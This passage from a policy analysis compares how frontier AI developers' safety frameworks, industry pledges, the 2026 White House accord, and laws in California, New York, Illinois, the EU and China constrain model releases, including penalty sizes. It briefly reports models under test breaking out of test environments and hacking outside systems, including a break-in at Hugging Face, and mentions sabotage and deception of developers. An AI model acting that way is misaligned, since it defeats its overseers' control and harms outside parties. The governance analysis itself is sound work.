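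Anthropic gave up the unilateral promise in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. It says the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would determine the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. It now treats the stronger measures as recommendations for the industry, and writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

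The existence of rivals is not enough to support this argument. In Gan's model, catastrophe becomes less likely even if only one lab nearly stops its research. A lone pause makes matters worse only if the company that pauses is much more careful than those that overtake it, or if its safety research depends on staying in front. Both may be true of Anthropic, but outsiders have to rely partly on the company's own judgment of how careful it is.

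The timing also invited suspicion. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had reported that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had crossed an older threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Crossing it would have required the company to show that it had dealt with the most pressing risks from misaligned models. Anthropic had already chosen to publish reports on sabotage by its models, so the timing does not prove that it rewrote the policy to escape this obligation. But it dropped its promise to pause before keeping that promise had ever required a great sacrifice.

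GovAI raises the possibility that rivals will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and would slow down only along with the rest of the industry. Nolan reports that by November several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab.

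Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, defends Anthropic's approach as a "race to the top". He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He still opposes a general halt, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. His account of recruiting is plausible for practices that cost little, but a long pause is harder for a rival to copy because it costs the rival sales as well as wages.

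In April 2026 Anthropic added a sentence to its policy clarifying that it could pause whenever it saw fit, which any company can do without a policy. Anthropic used that freedom in November, when it delayed its next model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart.

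Amodei's latest proposal separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it wants everyone to do, much as the policy does. He wants lawmakers to make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company also plans to produce a policy on the pace of development by 15 January 2027.

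### What happens when a rival is less careful

In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to "adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) linked the change to growing competitive pressure. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, determine that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The clause was still in place when OpenAI reaffirmed the framework in May 2026, but the rewrite that began in August could remove or change it.

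Public acknowledgement is the most useful of these conditions, because it would let outsiders see when a company abandons its promise. The condition about added risk is weaker than it looks. If a rival had released a model that gives real help with biological weapons, OpenAI could argue that a second such model adds little risk, since anyone who wants the help can already get it. A third company could make the same argument about the first two, and the safeguards of all three would move towards those of the least careful company.

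Google DeepMind also wrote, in the February 2025 version of its framework, that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

Anthropic's clauses instead add duties to a lower starting point. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it matches them. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

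These clauses leave out a lot. For example, three companies might be about to build highly capable models, two with strong safeguards and one with weak ones. If Anthropic is one of the two with strong safeguards, neither duty to delay applies, because it is not clearly ahead and one of its competitors has weak safeguards. If American developers are usually only a few months apart, as Amodei believes, Anthropic will seldom have the clear lead that the first clause requires.

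Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Evaluators working inside several companies could supply some of this information, if the companies let them report what safeguards each company has.

### The case for letting companies write the rules

Company staff know their models before anyone else does, and they can change a bad rule quickly. Anthropic's original policy called for tests every three months. The company found that this led its teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing, and in October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months. A legislature that had written the three-month rule into law might have needed years to correct it. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

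A threshold also gives a company a reason to prepare before its models become dangerous. In October 2024 Anthropic described the defences it was building for future models that might help with weapons: vetting for users who need looser safeguards, filters that block harmful exchanges immediately, slower monitoring, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. These take months to build, so a company that waited until tests showed a model had crossed the threshold would have to choose between a long delay and an unsafe release.

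Published goals can have a similar effect. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the target of being able, by 1 January 2027, to find jailbreaks in its biological-weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal on 6 October, after comparing its automated system with the bounties it had run between April and September. Anthropic judged its own success, but it did at least use a specific comparison that it could have failed.

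GovAI says companies' safety frameworks served as a foundation for California's and New York's frontier AI laws and for the European Union's AI Act. Without a tested practice to copy, lawmakers would have had to guess what a reasonable company could do.

### What a breach costs the company

One argument against these frameworks is that the same company writes the rules, measures its own compliance and decides what to do about a failure. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, concluded that the policy needed more flexibility and better tracking of compliance, and doubled the interval between tests. The lapses were small and the longer interval may well have been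 an improvement, but a regulated firm that missed a deadline could not normally respond by doubling the time allowed.

Anthropic and OpenAI can each revise their frameworks without outside permission. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, but outsiders are not guaranteed a chance to object beforehand. The goals in Anthropic's safety roadmap are even easier to change. The company describes them as public goals rather than hard commitments, though it promises to avoid lowering one simply because it has failed to reach it.

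Employees are best placed to object. At least 200 of Anthropic's staff see the full Risk Report, and any employee can report a suspected breach anonymously. The company must investigate, tell the board promptly if it confirms a serious safety problem, and protect the person who reported it. It also promises not to use contracts to stop former employees from raising safety concerns. An employee who resigns in protest can hurt the company's reputation and recruitment, but only if the breach is clear enough for others to recognise. The terms "significantly more capable" and "a strong argument" leave a good deal of room for honest disagreement about whether there was a breach.

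The frameworks themselves impose no fines and give no outsider the power to stop a launch. In the two-company example, they make it more likely that someone will notice a skipped test, but the only penalty is whatever customers, staff and investors choose to impose, unless a law adds one. As with Astra's delay, it is hard to separate the frameworks' effect on release dates from other causes.

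## What voluntary pledges and industry bodies require

Four pledges made since 2023 cover the testing of frontier models, and OpenAI and Anthropic are the only large developers that signed all four. A company can rewrite its own safety framework when a rival pulls ahead, but a pledge signed jointly with rivals is harder to drop quietly. A joint pledge also gives each company some reason to expect that the others will test too.

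| Pledge | Companies that signed | Notable absentees | Promise on testing | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, then eight more in September | xAI, Chinese developers | Have staff and outsiders test models before release | None |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 16, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI | DeepSeek, Alibaba | Set thresholds for severe risks, and do not develop or release a model if safeguards cannot keep it below them | Publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025 |
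| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Amazon, Microsoft, Chinese developers | Monitor models during training and use, and have others check the monitoring | None at first; the companies agreed dates in December |
| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Ten, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI | Google, Meta, and the US and Chinese governments | Outside testing "where appropriate" | None |

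All four are voluntary, and a company that breaks one owes no fine.

### Testing in 2023, a limit in 2024

The 2023 commitments rely on red teaming, in which experts deliberately try to make a model fail or do harm. The companies promised the Biden administration both internal and external red teaming, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). They did not promise any particular amount, so a week of work by a few contractors could have satisfied the pledge. Another law firm, Slaughter and May, noted in *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* that the companies would be testing their models before release anyway, and that the pledge did not specify what the tests would involve or who would run them.

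The promise also applied only to future models more capable than those already available, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* explained. It did not cover a new model that merely equalled GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, even though such a model could be just as useful to a criminal. The commitments were meant to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues. Congress has passed no such rules, so the 2023 commitments arguably still apply.

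Under the Seoul commitments, each company decides in advance how much severe risk would be intolerable, for example from a model that helps novices make a biological weapon. It then tests the model, adds safeguards, and releases it only if it judges the remaining risk to be below that threshold. If no safeguard is good enough, the company has promised to withhold the model or even stop developing it. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* reported that Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, stressed that Chinese and Emirati companies had made this promise too.

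Of the four pledges, only Seoul's includes a promise to hold back a dangerous model, and it makes no exception for cases where a rival is less careful. But each company chooses its own threshold, runs the tests and judges the safeguards. OpenAI has since reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival is less careful, and Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause even if its rivals do not. Because each company still decides which risks are intolerable, neither change necessarily broke the Seoul pledge, and rivals have little reason to rely on each other's limits.

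The Seoul pledge does seem to have led companies to publish frameworks. They had to do so by the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, and both Meta's Frontier AI Framework and a revised framework from Google DeepMind are dated that month, probably partly because of the deadline. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published a framework, but only the company knows whether it would really cancel a launch. Several studies have since scored how well companies kept their 2023 and 2024 promises.

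Much less detail is available on the Paris Call. The Next Web (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that six countries, including France and Canada, joined the ten companies. The signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. They did not agree on a common limit on risk, and "where appropriate" lets a company decide that outside testing is not appropriate for the model it is about to launch.

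### The White House accord

The September 2026 accord came after a series of accidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that models under test had reached systems outside their test environments. President Trump and six executives signed it at the White House on 29 September. Its full name is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, though "super intelligence" is only Trump's preferred term for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83*. The text itself has the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to the wording published in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have:

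1. Internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment (whether they pursue the aims their developers intended) during training and deployment. The controls should cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not break into systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
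3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the staff and the auditors, and ensures that the company deals with the problems they identify.

The reference to training is an advance on 2023, because it covers unreleased models such as those that broke into Hugging Face. The board committee could also matter, because under the accord directors should hear from the safety staff and auditors as well as from the executives who want to launch. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

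The accord's provisions on testing before release, however, are weaker than the Seoul pledge's. The accord doesn't specify which tests to run, how long they should last or what results would stop a launch. Auditors check whether a company's controls work "as intended", but each company decides what its controls are intended to do. A company that requires eight weeks of biological tests before every launch and one that requires an afternoon of automated questions can both pass the audit if they follow their own rules. Financial auditors, by contrast, compare a company's accounts with standards that other companies also have to follow.

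The accord could still make the Seoul promise more credible. If a company's controls bar it from releasing a model above a certain threshold, an auditor who finds that it released one anyway can report the breach to the board. The audits' effect will therefore depend on how demanding each company's own rules are. The signers also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which could eventually give auditors a common benchmark (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

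For now, each company sets its own minimum safety requirements and hires the auditor that checks them. Only the company's executives and directors can delay a release.

### The December deadlines

The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the six companies agreed deadlines with the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that Trump set up after the signing. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments that the White House published that evening. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have in place minimum internal standards for those controls, and its independent board committee should meet to review compliance. SpaceX now appears on the list of companies in place of xAI,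 which it owns.

The accord sets no date for finishing an audit. A company could hire its auditor on 31 December, launch a new model in February, and receive the first report in the summer without missing a deadline. Frontier models come out faster than that. Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, between the signing of the accord and the company's deadline for having an auditor. To affect a particular release, an auditor would have to start work before the launch date was fixed and finish before the launch.

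The six companies could adopt six different standards, although the phrase "minimum internal standards" may suggest a minimum level of testing. It is also unclear how firm the dates are. The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) called them firm deadlines, but Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reported that the companies "will aim" to meet them. Faisal also reported that nobody has defined the "critical areas" in which the new controls are supposed to monitor models.

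Hiring an auditor will be a bigger change for some companies than for others. OpenAI and Anthropic already work with outside evaluators such as METR, and since the accord allows an "auditor or evaluator", they may be able to count an existing arrangement towards it. A company without an outside evaluator has four weeks from the December meeting to find a firm that understands frontier models, agree on what it may see, and sign a contract. Few organisations have that expertise, and a rushed contract may give the auditor little access.

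Government oversight is also at an early stage. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force. He and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, will run its working group on the accord. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. That period ends in mid-February, about two weeks after the companies' January deadline. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force had also commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. The task force could use the study to supply the common standard that the accord lacks.

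### What "morally binding" is worth

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), compared it to a constitution. But the White House announced no means of enforcing the accord, as Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

A company that breaks its promises may still face legal action. The Federal Trade Commission can act against firms that deceive consumers, and it might have a case against a company that advertised its audits but ignored them. Investors might sue if a prospectus described safety checks that the company did not carry out. Duball observed that Trump left out the commission when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. Days later, however, he chose its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, to help lead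 the task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*).

The administration can also pressure a company by means outside the accord. In June an export-control directive cut off access to two of Anthropic's models, so the executives who signed in September knew how much damage the government could do to a business. In October the task force warned AI companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", referring to both slow reporting of incidents and weak responses to them. Yet Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting. A company that cuts its tests short therefore has to guess whether the government would notice and, if so, whether it would act.

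A company that skips a test may therefore now face a penalty, but that penalty is vague and depends on politics. A fixed penalty would be more useful to a careful company, which could then predict how its rivals would behave.

The accord has had little time to affect releases. Anthropic delayed training its next model after signing, but Amodei presented the delay as the company's own initiative. OpenAI delayed Astra before the accord existed. If a board committee postponed a launch because of an auditor's report, that might be evidence of an effect, but no company is due to have these committees and auditors in place before the end of January.

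### Supporters and critics of the accord

Supporters say the industry is taking on duties that Congress has failed to impose. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Londono, of the libertarian Cato Institute, called the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but wrote in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) that it left questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord was meant to balance regulation with room for innovation, including innovation in safety.

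The case for the accord is strongest if it precedes a law rather than replacing one. The signers wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps" over time, and Mark Zuckerberg and Amodei both called the accord a start. Lawmakers would learn from a trial period which audits found real problems and which only produced paperwork.

Trump does not appear to want that next step. On the day of the signing, he promised that the government would not limit AI development or support calls for guardrails (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He argued that it is very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models. This is a fair point, but it also applies to the independent auditors on whom the accord relies.

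Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, objected to putting so much faith in companies to police themselves and warned that hacking incidents would have greater consequences as models improved. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the dynamics of the race would reduce the harm. Rugaber and colleagues add that the companies were already doing, or had already promised, some of what they pledged.

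Pascal's "only" is too strong, since customers and employees also influence how companies test. But his point about the race is hard to answer, because an accord that lets every company choose its own test doesn't remove the commercial reasons to choose a short one.

Microsoft, which did not sign, now asks for much more. In December, its *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) called for governments to test the most advanced models before release and for the law to make those tests mandatory. The proposal also serves Microsoft's interests, because the rule would bind its competitors at least as much as Microsoft itself. This doesn't count against the proposal, since rules of this kind work by binding everyone.

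### The Frontier Model Forum and a standards authority

Companies also cooperate through permanent bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023, just after the first White House pledge. *AI companies promised the White House to self regulate one year*, a review of that pledge, describes the Forum as a nonprofit that promotes discussion and action on AI safety. Its members compare testing methods, publish guidance and share information about threats. If one company's testers discover a jailbreak that works on many models, the others can check their own models before criminals find it.

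This sharing makes good testing cheaper, but it does not oblige anyone to test. The forum has no power to approve or block a member's release. It may become more important, because Faisal reports that the task force and the six companies will communicate through it. That would be convenient, although Microsoft helped found the forum and has not signed the accord, while Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the accord but were not among the founders.

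In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed a stronger body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which the American securities industry regulates its own brokers. By mid-September OpenAI was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Two weeks later, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report that named the planned body and noted that the companies had at first wanted federal oversight.

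FINRA writes detailed rules, inspects firms, fines them and can expel them. It can also refuse to admit a firm, which is a serious power because the law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong. A similar body for AI could decide what the accord leaves to each company. It could set one minimum standard for all its members, send its own inspectors, and set known penalties for breaches.

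FINRA mainly controls who may do business, not each product they sell. An AI industry body closely modeled on FINRA could suspend a developer that skipped its tests, but to stop one dangerous model it would also need the right to approve models individually. Members could grant that right by contract, promising to wait for approval before each launch. The contract would not bind companies that had not joined, and a member facing a long delay could resign. Only a law requiring every frontier developer to belong would prevent companies from staying out or resigning.

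If the largest companies design an industry body, it might also set minimum requirements that suit them. If a required test cost $50 million, Google could pay for it far more easily than a new competitor could. If the members kept the test cheap to avoid that problem, it might find too little. Government supervision is one possible check, as in finance, where the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees FINRA.

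### The antitrust problem

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement on how to test whether a model can help someone make biological weapons resembles the joint safety standards common in many industries, and courts usually weigh the benefits of such standards against the harm to competition. Courts treat agreements to restrict supply much more harshly, and a agreement that no company will release a model before March looks more like one of those. An agreement to require a minimum amount of testing has features of both, because a compulsory eight-week test also keeps the model off the market for eight weeks.

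Chatbot subscribers filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. The subscribers allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slower development. Similar public statements do not prove an agreement, since each executive may have reached the same view separately. But plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses, and even a weak case can make lawyers wary of further meetings between companies.

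The companies disagree about how much antitrust law hinders cooperation on safety. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said safety work need not wait for one. The two positions are compatible if they concern different kinds of work. Engineers can share a jailbreak or a test method at little legal risk, but a company would want legal protection before agreeing to delay its next model if the others do the same.

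The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about a waiver. Most who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Guidance would leave the law unchanged and tell companies which agreements the government did not intend to challenge. But it would not bind private plaintiffs, so it could not have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit. Ferguson's place on the task force has the same limitation, since his agency is unlikely to challenge commitments he helped arrange but others can still sue.

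The September accord keeps this risk low because each company makes promises about its own controls, and none promises its rivals that it will slow down or wait. For the same reason, the accord does little to change what a company gains by launching first.

Antitrust law also limits how companies could punish one another for breaking a pledge. In the model by Han and colleagues, pledges worked only when someone could effectively slow down a developer that broke its word. Rivals that did this themselves, for example by jointly refusing to supply the offender with computing power, could be sued for an illegal boycott. A standards authority that refused to approve a model would run a similar risk, since the developer could claim that its competitors had used the authority to keep it out of the market. FINRA has considerable protection from such claims because Congress gave it a role in law and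 a federal agency supervises it. An AI authority founded by contract alone would lack both that legal role and federal supervision.

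## What the law requires, and who can stop a release

Unlike a contract, a law can bind companies that never agreed to it. Lawmakers have used three approaches: a duty to publish safety rules and follow them, a duty to test to an outside standard, and a power to block or recall a model. California, New York and Illinois rely on companies' published rules. The European Union combines an outside standard with a power to recall models, and China requires companies to pass an assessment before they open a chatbot to the public.

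The table applies the five questions to each law as of early December 2026.

| Law | Who sets the minimum | Who checks | Who can delay a release | Maximum penalty | Known effect on releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The company | The attorney general | Nobody | $1 million per violation | None shown |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The company | State officials | Nobody | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Too early |
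| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027, with audits from 2028 | The company | An auditor that the company hires, and the attorney general | Nobody | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Too early |
| EU AI Act, enforceable against frontier developers since August 2026 | The Act for the quality of tests, the company for acceptable risk | The European Commission | The Commission, but only after launch | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Hard to separate from other causes |
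| China's generative AI measures, in force since August 2023 | A national standard | Internet regulators | The regulators, before a public launch | Suspension of the service | Some public launches waited for clearance |

### Three states and the duty to keep one's own rules

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Its main duties apply to developers of these models with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in one incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight,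 or evading control.

The framework must cover ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the decision to release. But the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires the company only to describe how it "approaches" each one. A company could comply by writing that it consults outside testers when its executives see fit, and then doing so. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework comes close to this, stating that the company "may" seek outside views.

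By the day of release, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators, which it can do in a system card. No official has to read the summary first, and the company can launch the model as soon as it publishes the summary. The company can also change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it could drop a test and launch a model before explaining the change.

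SB 53 does cover some work before release. The framework has to address the company's internal use of its models, and the company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from that use, normally every three months. The law also protects employees who assess such risks if they report a danger or a violation to the attorney general.

The rules on reporting accidents are narrower. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. California said that OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Most of the definition requires death, injury or harm from a catastrophe. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if it does so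 outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour and the deception shows materially greater catastrophic risk. An intrusion that injures nobody will therefore often go unreported. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI wanted the state to toughen the law, which the company had once opposed.

New York's legislature went further in 2025, when it passed a bill that would have barred a developer from releasing a model that the developer itself determined would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", according to MultiState, a government-relations firm. A 2026 amendment, which appears in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced that text with transparency and reporting duties. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* found the scope and core requirements of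 New York's and California's laws largely identical. However, New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and it has kept the power to make further rules, which could require more detail.

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and show it all the material it reasonably needs, including passages missing from the public documents. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the auditor must report whether the company substantially complied with its rules, where it departed from them, and how good its internal controls are. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. This is much stronger than the White House accord, which doesn't require companies to publish anything. But the auditor still compares the company with a framework that the company wrote, and a yearly audit may come long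 after a launch.

The framework duty in Illinois also starts only in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). If frontier companies keep releasing models every few months, they will launch several before the first audit.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) presents SB 53 as a response to an "evidence dilemma": lawmakers who act early may lock in bad rules, and those who wait may leave people exposed. Companies know the most about their models, so the law lets them design the precautions and requires them to disclose evidence that can inform later laws. There is a good argument for starting this way, but the approach works only if the state can check what it receives. California still has to build its capacity to evaluate models and make sure that it hears about serious incidents.

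The cutoff of 10^26 calculations may also become outdated. If a company finds a way to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing power, the law might not cover the new model even though it still covers an older, weaker one. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

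### Europe's outside standard

The EU AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's cutoff. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft.

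These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. A company that wanted to replace eight weeks of biological tests with an afternoon of automated questions could do so in California by rewriting its framework. In Europe, it would also have to justify the shorter test as the state of the art.

A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains the Act's requirements in more detail. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the Act, and one that refuses has to show it some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter.

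Under that chapter, companies must examine four dangers: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must normally bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has looked for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. They also send a report on the model to the Commission's AI Office around the time of release. The EU sets a minimum for the quality of the tests, but each company still decides how much risk is acceptable.

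Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It does not approve models in advance, so a company can release a model first and dispute any objections afterwards. A recall could work well against a model that runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer can switch off access, but it would do little about an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and keep.

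### China's test before launch

Chinese companies need clearance before a public launch. The 2023 measures require a security assessment and a filing with regulators for generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, a category that in practice includes general chatbots. Research models and services that the Chinese public cannot use are exempt.

The technical standard that regulators issued in February 2024, and later turned into a national standard, sets numerical pass rates. The company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks and test the model on a sample of at least 1,000 of them. At least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer. It may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer, which stops a company from passing with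 a chatbot that refuses everything.

Most of the 31 risks concern content, such as subversion of state power, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and privacy violations. A model that gave 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 would pass. That tolerance may be reasonable for rude or inaccurate answers, but one correct answer about making a virus more contagious could do enormous harm. The pass rates also measure what a model writes in response to fixed questions, whereas OpenAI's cybersecurity experts had Astra attack real software for 41 hours.

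China's rule has the most visible effect on release dates. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, when regulators cleared a first group of services. Baidu may have needed some of those months to finish the product. But a Chinese company that wants to launch early needs official approval, while an American company's executives can make that decision themselves.

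### A fine worth eight minutes of revenue

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $185 million a day. At that rate, the company takes in the equivalent of SB 53's maximum fine for one violation in just under eight minutes.

The gain from releasing early is smaller than the company's revenue, however, because most revenue comes from models already on sale and the company has to pay for computing power and staff. Suppose launching six weeks sooner raised revenue by 1% during those weeks. That would bring in about $78 million, and if a quarter remained after costs, the gain would be about $19 million. A $1 million fine, if it were certain to be imposed, would take back roughly a twentieth of that gain.

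In the earlier example of two companies, the expected penalty had to reach $10 million to keep them running the long test. Penalties under SB 53 could reach that amount only if the attorney general proved ten violations and a court imposed the maximum for each. The law doesn't specify how to count violations. A skipped test might count as a single violation, or each misleading document the company publishes about the test might count as another.

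The fine also looks small beside the harm the law addresses, since a catastrophic risk starts at $1 billion in damage, a thousand times the maximum penalty. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter predecessor, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill would have set fines of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. If training used $500 million worth of computing power, those fines could have reached $50 million and $150 million. Lawmakers later cut the maximum in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

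New York made a similar cut to its maximum fines. The 2025 bill allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the amendment lowered these limits to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

European fines can be much larger. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate, annual revenue would be $68 billion, and a 3% fine would be about $2 billion. Even a one-in-200 chance of paying that fine would carry an expected cost of about $10 million, the amount in the two-company example. However, the Commission must keep fines proportionate, and it calculates the maximum from the previous financial year's revenue, which favours a company whose sales are growing quickly.

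### How a promise becomes enforceable

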